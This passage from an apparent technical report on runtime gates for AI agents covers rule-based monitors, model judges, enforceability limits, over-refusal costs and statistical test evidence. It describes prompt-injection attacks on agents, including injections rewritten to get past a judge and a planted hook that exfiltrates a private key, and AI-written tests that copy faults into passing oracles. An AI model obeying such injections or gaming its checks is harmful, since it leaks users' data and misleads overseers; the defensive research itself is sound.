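Refusing by default can also leave much of an agent's work undone. *Kairos* reports that when its monitor refused everything its rules could not positively approve, the agent completed 42.7 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks in runs without attacks, compared with 85.1 per cent for the full system. Still, when a missing rule makes the monitor refuse, somebody complains that the agent cannot do its job. If the monitor permits actions by default, the first sign of a missing rule may be a leak. The complaints also create a risk, because staff respond to them by granting exceptions, and Carlucci and colleagues included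 the build-up of permission exceptions among the patterns they described.

### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule computes its verdict from the proposed call and the recorded state. An engineer can write down exactly when it must return Block, and the same inputs always give the same verdict. This helped in one of the airline tasks, where a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. Without the checks, the weaker models that Reddy and colleagues tried handled this task correctly in at most one of 16 attempts. With the checks, they handled it correctly in all 16, because the check is based on the booking itself, not on what the customer says.

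No such rule can decide whether the user wanted to send a particular email to the accountant. A second AI model can try to judge this by reading the user's request, the proposed call and the task history. But nobody can write an exact specification of "what the user meant", so the firm can only measure how often the judge is wrong. The judge also has to read text that an attacker may have written, so it too is exposed to prompt injection.

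*Kairos* combines rules with a judge. A policy file lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor refuses any action a rule forbids, and releases an action if the values that control it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. Everything else goes to the judge, which cannot overturn the monitor's refusals. Although the judge's reasoning has no exact specification, the limit on its authority does, so a row can include that limit and a test can check it.

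With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the rules released 83 per cent of actions in attack-free runs without consulting the judge, and the judge refused only one of the rest. Attacks succeeded in 47.0 per cent of cases with no defence and in 2.7 per cent with the full system. Removing the judge and refusing every action the rules left open made no measurable difference to the 2.7 per cent, so the security on this benchmark came from the rules. The judge allowed legitimate work that would otherwise have been refused.

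AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers had to connect the monitor through an adapter instead of placing it at the boundary of a real machine. They ran each configuration once. In a separate test with a smaller agent model, an attacking model rewrote its injections over six rounds to get past the defence, and 8.8 per cent succeeded. The successful ones exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, which the judge treated as permission for whatever the document said.

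Fixed rules have a different weakness, which is the information they work from. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, separate it out with an inequality. Let $c$ be the true context of a call, including the correct labels and approvals, and $\hat c$ the context that the gate receives. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe call allowed}) \le \Pr(\hat c \ne c) + \Pr(\text{unsafe call allowed} \mid \hat c = c)$$

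Careful rule-writing, or a proof, can reduce the last term to zero, but neither changes $\Pr(\hat c \ne c)$, the probability that the gate's information is wrong. That kind of error is how the salary list labeled "public" is released.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping actions

Some properties are beyond any gate of this kind, however good its information. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can achieve if it only watches a run step by step and stops it before a violation. He showed that such a monitor can enforce nothing but safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing is beyond repair once it has occurred. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of runs that the policy permits, $\sigma$ a run, and $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if

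$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

In words, every run that violates the policy reaches a step after which no continuation $\tau$ can bring it back within the policy.

One of Schneider's example rules, that a program must not send messages after it has read a file, is almost the same as the office agent's first rule. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Any run that breaks the rule does so at a definite step, when it sends the message, so the monitor can stop the run just before that.

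His example of a guarantee outside the limit is that a customer who pays will receive the service. While a customer who has paid is still waiting, the guarantee is not yet broken, because the service may come at the next step. The monitor therefore never has a right moment to intervene, and stopping the run would ensure that the customer gets nothing. The office agent's gate likewise can't guarantee that every deletion a manager approves will eventually take place.

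A deadline turns such a guarantee into a safety property, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can't enforce this rule because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it.

The firm's real goal, that outsiders learn nothing from the salary list, lies outside the limit for another reason. Whether a message reveals something about the list depends on what the agent would have written if the list had been different, and the monitor observes only the actual run. The office agent's first rule is a cruder substitute that a gate can enforce, but it also blocks harmless mail. Once the agent has read a confidential file, it cannot send the accountant even holiday greetings for the rest of the task.

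The office gate refuses single calls and lets the agent continue. Schneider found that this does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies compared with halting the agent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) looks more closely at monitors that can suppress or insert actions. It requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must pass on each permitted action before it considers the next, suppression and insertion do not let the monitor enforce any more policies.

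They do add something when two sequences count as equivalent. Suppose a policy requires users to log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same result as the authenticated one alone. A monitor can drop the first login and wait. If the authenticated login follows, the result is the same, and if it never comes, the program has not violated the policy. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot handle this case correctly.

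Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks every call is sound. Schneider points out that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so several monitors working together enforce all their policies, and builders can add mechanisms one by one. The effect on useful work is less predictable, because each addition may block some of it, and *Agenra* reports that even a wider permission can break a workflow.

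### Holding an action before release

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a study of monitors for industrial control computers, notes that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties of a kind that Schneider had ruled out. *Kairos* applies this ability in practice. Its monitor can release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues and decide once more evidence has come in.

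The paper's example is a programming agent that follows a setup guide from an untrusted source. One step is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the code's history. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing this one might break the setup, but allowing it might install an attacker's program. The monitor writes the hook to a copy of the files that only the agent sees. When the agent saves a change, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The rules block that request. With this evidence, the judge discards the hook, which was never in the user's own files.

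The monitor holds different kinds of actions in different ways. It can keep file changes in a copy. It can delay an outgoing request while the agent continues with a stand-in reply, provided the agent doesn't need the real one. It can't delay a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the contents, so the judge has to decide at once. The monitor also can't erase the agent's memory. If the judge discards an email, the agent still has a reply suggesting that it was sent, so the monitor has to tell the agent that it wasn't.

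Holding actions reduces usefulness most on long tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1 per cent of its tasks with *Kairos*, compared with 55.5 per cent for an agent with no defence in the AgentDyn paper. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 per cent. For the office agent, holding outside mail until the end of the task would probably do little harm, since few later steps depend on a reply.

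### The coverage matrix

With a mechanism in every row, the table looks finished. Tripathi and colleagues turn this kind of completeness into a score. Their coverage matrix sets families of security items, including published control categories, threat classes and system components, against the controls in their software. An item counts as mapped if at least one control enforces it, monitors it or records it for audit. For $n$ items, coverage is the mapped share:

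$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{mapped}(f_i)$$

Because of the "or" in that definition, full coverage does not mean that every failure vector is blocked. If the office gate had blocking mechanisms for four of its six failure vectors and only logged the other two, its coverage would be 100 per cent, but it would still let two kinds of forbidden call through.

Even a control meant to block an action may never run, because the call takes a path that bypasses it or because nobody attached the tag it depends on. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not prove security. Their matrix gives every threat class a control, but in their tests the software let 44 of 842 forbidden actions proceed without restriction. It missed nine of 43 attempts to escape the agent's sandbox or reach a forbidden network, mainly because its classification of commands was incomplete.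 It also let seven of 128 outside actions go ahead without the human approval they required, mainly because a risk tag was missing.

Of the 798 actions the software caught, it denied 619 and sent 121 to a person for approval. In the other 58, it steered an agent that was running out of budget towards saving a usable result. A request for approval stops a forbidden action only if the person says no. A more informative matrix would therefore show in each cell whether the control blocks the action, requests approval or only records it, and whether anyone has seen the control triggered by a real attempt.

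### Mechanisms that fail together

Builders often match an important failure vector with two mechanisms. If each misses 1 per cent of forbidden calls and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given forbidden call is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, or 0.01 per cent.

Now suppose that a tenth of each mechanism's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both at once. Let $p$ be the chance that one mechanism misses and $\beta$ the shared fraction. The shared cause contributes $\beta p$, and the remaining misses coincide only by chance:

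$$P(\text{both miss}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.001081$$

That is about 0.11 per cent, nearly eleven times the figure for independent mechanisms, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third mechanism with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 0.10 per cent, while three independent mechanisms would lower it to 0.0001 per cent. Once there are two mechanisms, removing a shared cause usually helps more than adding a third mechanism.

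For the office gate, the obvious shared cause of failure is a wrong label. The firm might back up the gate's first rule with a scanner that searches outgoing mail for confidential attachments. If the scanner reads the same labels as the gate, one wrong label makes both fail. A scanner that compares outgoing text with the payroll records doesn't depend on the label, but it could still miss a summary in different words.

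The risk formula of Tripathi and colleagues has no term for causes that make several controls fail together. It multiplies the fractions that each control is expected to miss, so two controls that are each 99 per cent effective are expected to miss 0.01 per cent between them. This omission does limited harm in their system, which uses the formula to rank actions and set thresholds for review, and never to permit an action that a firm rule forbids. It could do more harm in a safety case, where a figure calculated this way could become the main claim.

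A judge built on the same model as the agent is another likely shared cause, because text that misleads one may mislead the other. The evidence is thin. *Kairos* paired agents and judges using models of three sizes, and scored each pair by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. The smallest model judging itself had the lowest score, 68.8 per cent, while the middle one judging itself tied for the highest, 93.1 per cent. All the models came from the same family, so the experiment can't show whether a judge from another developer would miss different attacks.

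### What mechanisms cost in blocked work

Reddy and colleagues used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes a booking database. The booking tools accept any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. As a result, 78 per cent of the failures the researchers observed left the database wrong without producing an error message. The study also gives unusually detailed figures on false blocks.

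They added four checks, covering cancellations, baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent had not read. Each check tested the proposed call against the database before the tool ran. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts without the checks (29.6 per cent) and in 105 of 250 with them (42.0 per cent). A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers did not repeat that run.

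So a gate can increase useful work, because a forbidden change to a booking also ruins the task. The individual checks varied enormously, however. The researchers called a block false if the benchmark's reference solution made the change that the check had refused. They audited the four checks and a fifth candidate:

| Check | Blocks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The booking must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
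| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Changes to baggage must follow the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy rules (the fifth candidate) | 18 | 3 |
| The number of passengers must not change | 9 | 0 |

Of the 320 blocks, 63 were false, about one in five, and the baggage check made 40 of those. That check was as deterministic as the others, so a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. Removing the cancellation check lowered the agent's success rate, while removing any one of the others raised it by a few points. Even removing the passenger check, which made no false blocks, raised it. Differences that small may be chance, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, the agent kept being refused and failed all five attempts.

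The audit counts only the changes the checks blocked, so it doesn't measure how many forbidden changes they let through. The researchers also wrote and tested the checks on the same 50 tasks, all in one domain. In a retail domain where the tools already enforced their own rules, success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent when checks were added. The drop could be due to chance, though the researchers traced most of it to a bug that blocked corrected requests.

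Tripathi and colleagues compared their software with a simpler system of user roles and lists of permitted tools, on a workload of their own. Their software caught 94.8 per cent of forbidden actions, compared with 67.1 per cent for the simpler system. But it also interfered with 4.2 per cent of legitimate actions, up from 2.1 per cent, and task completion fell from 90.7 to 86.9 per cent. The median decision took 71 milliseconds instead of 38, a difference a user would hardly notice.

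The false-block rate of 4.2 per cent comes from a workload in which 43 per cent of the actions were forbidden. When forbidden actions are rarer, a larger share of the gate's interventions affect legitimate actions. If the office agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are forbidden, then at the same rates the gate would catch about 95 of the 100 forbidden actions and interfere with about 416 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. Roughly four in five interventions would be on legitimate actions. If each intervention is a request for approval, the manager faces the kind of overload that Microsoft's red team exploited.

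## What makes a test good evidence for its mechanism

A passed test is evidence that a mechanism works only if the test would probably have failed without that mechanism. Suppose a tester proposes sending an email to an outside address and no email arrives. The gate may have stopped it, or the test machine may have had no network connection.

The office agent's third rule shows how to tell such cases apart. It forbids deleting a file without an approval that names that exact file. The failure vector is that the gate accepts an approval for a different file. The approval might name another file, or someone might have replaced the file with a new one of the same name after the manager approved the deletion.

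### The parts of a test

A test has a starting state, an input, an oracle and an observation. Here the starting state is a folder with an old price list and the salary list, plus a manager's approval to delete the price list. The input is a call to delete the salary list. The oracle is the rule that the test passes if the salary list still exists with its contents unchanged, and the observation is how the tester checks this.

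The starting state is easy to get wrong. If the tester forgets to record an approval, even a gate that accepts any approval for any file will pass the test, because there is no approval for it to accept.

The tester should also check the result in the file store itself, by a route that doesn't depend on the gate, because the gate's log records its decision and not what happened to the file. If the software that runs the tools treats a late verdict as permission, the log will contain a "Block" entry even though the salary list has been deleted. A check made too soon can also miss an error, since a tool that saves up deletions and carries them out once a minute leaves the file in place for a while after a wrong Allow. For the mail rules, a test server that accepts every message and delivers none lets the tester count the messages that left the gate.

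### Three checks on a pass

The tester can first remove the mechanism from a copy of the gate and run the test again, and the salary list should now disappear. If it doesn't, something else was protecting it. Perhaps the test file was read-only, or the call contained a mistake and the tool rejected it. The original pass is then no evidence that the approval check works. If the design has two mechanisms against the same vector, the tester has to switch off both in the copy, because either one alone may protect the file. A formal proof can also hold for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

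The next test uses a matching legitimate action. From the same starting state, the agent proposes to delete the price list, which the manager did approve, and the file should be deleted. This test is needed because a gate that refuses everything would pass every attack test. The pair is most informative when the two calls differ only in one respect, here the file they name, because that difference must then explain the different outcomes. The baggage check in the airline study by Reddy and colleagues blocked mostly legitimate changes, which a suite of attacks alone would not have revealed.

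Programmers already combine two kinds of test to check repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how they are used in SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems for AI models, to judge whether a model has fixed a fault. Some tests must fail on the original code and pass after the fix. Others must pass before and after, to check that the fix has not broken anything else.

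Finally, the tester has to confirm that the system reaches the mechanism under realistic settings. A test might call the approval check directly, while the installed system sends deletions through an older tool that bypasses it. A test might also pass only because the tester attached a risk tag by hand, of the kind that was sometimes missing in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues. If the test includes an AI model and the model doesn't propose the deletion, the salary list survives even though the approval check has done nothing. It is better to test the mechanism by sending the call straight to the approval check, and then to run the whole system with its production settings. The log from that second run can show whether the approval check ran on that particular call.

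### Four broken gates

Removing a mechanism is the crudest way to break it. In mutation testing, a subtler method, engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many the tests catch. A tool usually makes the changes, for example by altering a constant or reversing a condition, but an engineer can write the broken versions by hand for one row of a small gate.

Here are four for the deletion row. The first gate has no approval check. The second accepts any approval on record, whichever file it names. The third compares file names but not the stored files behind them. The fourth refuses every deletion. The table shows which of four tests catch each one:

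| Test | No approval check | Any approval will do | Compares names only | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No approval on record; delete the salary list | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| B. Approval for the price list; delete the salary list | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| C. Approval for the price list; delete the price list | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| D. Approval for the price list, then another file takes its name; delete that file | caught | caught | caught | missed |

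The mutation score is the number of broken versions the tests catch, divided by the number that differ in behaviour from the original:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{versions caught}}{\text{versions made} - \text{versions that behave the same}}$$

Test A alone scores 1/4, and test B alone scores 2/4. Tests B and C together score 3/4, and adding test D brings the score to 4/4.

Tests C and D would score 4/4 without test B, but that score covers only the broken versions that somebody made. A fifth gate might ignore names and check only whether the file has changed since the latest approval. It would correctly allow the agent to delete the price list in test C and protect the replacement file in test D. Only test B would catch it, because the salary list has not changed and the gate would let the agent delete it.

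Engineers leave out of the count any altered version that behaves exactly like the original. For example, a gate that checks an approval's expiry date before its file name, instead of after, may return the same verdict on every call, and then no test should catch it. No automatic procedure can always identify such versions, so people have to inspect the ones the tests miss. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) used up to 50,302 altered versions of a single program, too many to inspect. It assumed that any version the program's full test suite missed was equivalent to the original, which in one program meant 35 per cent of the versions. This assumption worked for comparing parts of a suite with the whole, but the builders of a gate can't use it because it would give their own full suite a perfect score by definition.

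### How much of the code the tests run

Coverage is easier to compute. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run, and decision coverage is the share of its branches that they take. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Aviation rules require it for the most critical aircraft software.

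Suppose the gate allows a deletion if the approval names this file, comes from a manager and has not expired. One approved deletion and one refusal because of an expired approval would run every statement, for 100 per cent statement coverage, without ever trying an approval for the wrong file. For MC/DC the tester needs four cases:

| Names this file | From a manager | Not expired | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
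| yes | yes | yes | Allow |
| no | yes | yes | Block |
| yes | no | yes | Block |
| yes | yes | no | Block |

Each Block case differs from the Allow case in one condition, so the four cases show that every condition matters. Testing every combination would take eight cases.

Even MC/DC does not detect missing code. If the programmer forgot to compare the file with the approval, the decision has only two conditions left, three test cases cover it completely, and the coverage report does not show that the comparison is missing.

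Researchers have long disputed how well coverage predicts fault detection. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, and measured how many altered versions of the programs each suite caught. When they ignored the number of tests in a suite, coverage and detection usually rose together. When they compared suites of equal size, the correlation dropped to between low and moderate, and for the date library Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. Bigger suites cover more code and catch more faults, so size explained much of the apparent relationship. They concluded that low coverage can reveal untested code, but high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective. They also found that a strict measure similar to MC/DC gave little information beyond simple statement coverage, and questioned whether the aviation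 requirement was worth its cost.

Six years later Holmes co-wrote a paper challenging this way of holding size fixed. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) points out that a suite either detects a particular real fault or does not, so if nearly all random suites of a given size detect it, coverage has little variation to explain. For one fault, over 90 per cent of suites containing a tenth of the available tests would detect it, and the highest possible correlation was then 0.56. A weak correlation in such data may therefore come from this limit rather than from a weak link between coverage and fault detection.

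Their own experiment was closer to what a tester does. For 231 real faults, they built test suites by adding either tests that raised code coverage or tests that caught more altered versions of the program (mutants). Both methods found more faults than random selections of the same size. Choosing by coverage did at least as well as choosing by mutation until there was no more code to cover, and using coverage first and then mutation worked best.

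For a gate, it makes sense to check coverage first and then run the tests on the broken versions to see whether the oracles detect the faults. Full coverage is a reasonable minimum for a program small enough to analyse, and the objection that MC/DC takes too much work has little force when the decision has three conditions.

### Letting a program choose the inputs

The tests so far use cases that somebody thought of. In property-based testing, the tester writes down a property that must hold in every case, and a tool generates thousands of cases and looks for one that breaks it. For the deletion rule, the tool could produce random sequences in which files appear, managers approve and withdraw deletions, somebody replaces a file, the gate restarts and the agent proposes calls. The property is that every file the agent deleted had a valid approval when it was deleted. When the tool finds a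 violation, it usually tries to shorten the sequence, so the programmer sees four steps instead of 200.

The test program has to keep its own simple record of approvals to check each case. If it uses the gate to determine which approvals are valid, it will repeat the gate's mistakes. It also has to check that every deletion with a valid approval goes ahead, because otherwise a gate that refuses everything will pass millions of cases.

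Randomly generated tests can leave the gate's comparison between file and approval almost untested. Suppose the tool picks one of 1,000 file names for each approval and one for each deletion. The two will match about once in 1,000 times, so nearly every generated deletion is an easy refusal. With five names, they match about once in five. The tester should count how many cases reached the comparison, because most of the total may not test it. The failure rate that a long run of passes can support is a separate statistical question.

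Fuzzing is a related method that feeds a program large amounts of malformed or unexpected input. Many fuzzers start from valid examples, alter them, and keep any altered input that makes the program run code it had not run before. This works well on the part of the gate that interprets addresses and file names, where the possible inputs are endless. The usual oracle checks only that the program doesn't crash or hang. A crash is a serious finding if the gate fails open, but this oracle can't detect a gate that allows the wrong deletion without crashing or hanging.

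Comparing two programs gives a better oracle. The tester can send each generated address to both the gate and the mail tool and flag any address that one classifies as internal and the other as external. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance, because any disagreement means one of the programs is wrong. The comparison still misses errors that both programs share.

### Tests written by AI models

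Programmers now often ask an AI model to write a program and then its tests. If the model misunderstood the rule, the same misunderstanding can end up in the test oracle.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared the tests that models wrote with and without seeing faulty code, using five models and three collections of programming tasks. From the faulty programs the models had written, they discarded those that failed more than half of the reference tests and kept the least obvious fault for each task. The models' tests detected about 14 per cent of the faults when the conversation already contained the faulty program as the model's own earlier answer, and 25 per cent when the model started afresh with only the task description. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing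 the code.

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct one. For the office gate, a test could trigger the fault by trying to delete the salary list with an approval for the price list, but miss it by expecting the deletion to succeed. Tests written from the description alone often triggered fewer faults than the others but detected more. Neither the number of tests nor coverage explained this, and coverage was above 95 per cent for every model in both arrangements. The researchers think the most likely explanation is the quality of the expected results, though they did not measure that directly.

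The percentages are low partly because the researchers chose difficult faults. They also inserted the faulty programs into the conversations, so the comparison isolates the effect of having seen the code. It doesn't show how much more a different model or a person would have caught than the same model starting afresh.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), by Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, gives a simple example of a test that copies a fault from the code it checks. A widely used Java function should report that two pieces of text are equal if they contain the same characters, even when the program stores them in different forms. The faulty version reported that they were unequal. A model that read this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, so the test passed on the faulty code and would have failed on the repaired code. The researchers then had models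 describe what the code was meant to do and write tests from that description, without seeing the code. This produced fewer tests that required wrong answers and more that exposed the fault. Giving models the description together with the code helped much less.

Neither coverage nor mutation testing reliably exposes this problem. The same three researchers collected 101,123 tests from 11 models for *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026). When the models saw correct code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage tended to find more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. The relationship was weak among suites from a single model, and it was weak everywhere when the models saw faulty code. Mutation testing was no use in that case because it starts with tests that pass on the existing code, which excludes the tests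 that would reveal the fault. If the office gate compares only names, a model that reads the gate's code might write a test requiring the gate to delete the replacement file. That test would raise the mutation score by catching many altered versions of the gate, even though it requires the faulty behaviour.

Other results vary widely. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests for AI-written code detected at most about 30 per cent of faults, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), many tests from three models contained wrong expectations about the code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests from a model given relevant project material caught 69 per cent of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2 per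 cent for existing human-written tests. But the human-written tests were general-purpose, not written to find the same bugs with the same material, and 29 bugs is a small sample.

For a gate, it is safer to give the model the rule and the failure vector, withhold the gate's code, and have a person check every oracle. That check is manageable because a row needs only a few oracles, and it is hard to do without because a wrong oracle that agrees with the gate produces a pass.

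### When accepted tests are wrong

Careful human review does not guarantee correct oracles either. In 2024 OpenAI selected the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from 1,699 SWE-bench candidates, after three experts had independently reviewed each candidate for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Developers then widely used the benchmark to report their models' progress. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

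They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and required code details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three issues at once and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

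These figures don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. The sample was also likely to include tests that reject correct work, because they produce failures, and to miss tests that accept incorrect work, because they produce passes.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are broken. Some have the opposite error, with tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks, and a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1 per cent.

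A narrow test of the office gate might require the exact words "no valid approval" in the refusal message, and a wide one might require the gate to notify the manager, which no rule mentions. Both tests would fail a gate that protects the file but doesn't do these things, and somebody would investigate. Running the suite on a second correct gate with different code can expose such tests early, since both gates should pass. A test that checks too little is more dangerous, because a pass gives nobody a reason to investigate. For example, a test that checks only whether a file called "salary list" still exists would pass a gate that let the agent replace the list with an empty file.

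## How much a run of passed tests supports

Even if the office gate passes every test in a well-designed suite, the firm still needs to know how often it might fail on calls that nobody tried. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. It had to handle $2^{54}$ multiplications, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, so the argument has to draw on its internal structure.

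Dijkstra's remark that testing can't show the absence of bugs is too strong when there are few possible inputs. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input proves a function correct if it has finitely many. Faster machines also help. A processor that performs a billion multiplications a second would finish those in Dijkstra's example in about seven months. The office gate's record has few enough states to test them all, but file names of 20 characters drawn from 40 symbols give about $10^{32}$ possibilities. The tester can only sample those, and how much the sample supports is a statistical question.

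### The bound from zero failures

Let $p$ be the probability that the gate allows a forbidden call, if someone picks the call at random from the forbidden calls the gate will meet in use. If the tester picks $n$ calls in this way, independently of each other, the probability that the gate passes every test is $(1-p)^n$. A large $p$ makes a long clean run unlikely. By convention, testers rule out any value of $p$ that would give a clean run a chance of 5 per cent or less:

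$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is very close to $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To rule out failure rates of 5 per cent or more, the tester therefore needs 59 passes and no failures. Being ten times stricter about the failure rate takes about ten times as many tests:

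| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Salako and Zhao explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that the 95 per cent means software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all the tests. It does not mean that this gate has a 95 per cent chance of being better than the bound, because that probability also depends on how good the gate was likely to be before testing.

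*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter in ordinary application code, which checked a model's answers before the user saw them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, an unusually long run. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the leak rate. But an AI-driven attacker produced the attacks and learned from earlier attempts, so they were not independent draws. The bound is at best a rough guide to how the filter would perform against that same attacker.

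### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, a critical system must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the same formula, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, so no test run can confirm that a system meets the requirement. The requirement is not absurdly strict, since Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that meeting it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

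*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several ways around the problem, including running many copies at once. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000.

Developers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of repair. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood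 and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

Builders can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in only about three executions in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Tests can't establish independence at such low failure rates either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent, but in fact do so once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure.

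Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by another route. Suppose an assessor starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A program that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of lasting as long again. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor needs to have seen a billion already. A development method's good record adds surprisingly little. If ten out of ten earlier products met their requirement, the same kind of reasoning leaves a 1-in-12 chance that the next one will not.

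An office gate is easier to test, because the number of decisions it makes matters more than how long it runs. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system can be an exception if it receives inputs rarely and can be run quickly in tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, checking the aviation requirement takes more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles one input a month.

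Suppose the office gate receives 10,000 forbidden calls a year, and the firm wants at most about a 1 per cent chance that any of them gets through. The failure rate must then be no more than one in a million, and showing this takes about three million passed tests. At 71 milliseconds per decision, the median that Tripathi and colleagues measured for their software, one machine could run that many tests in two and a half days.

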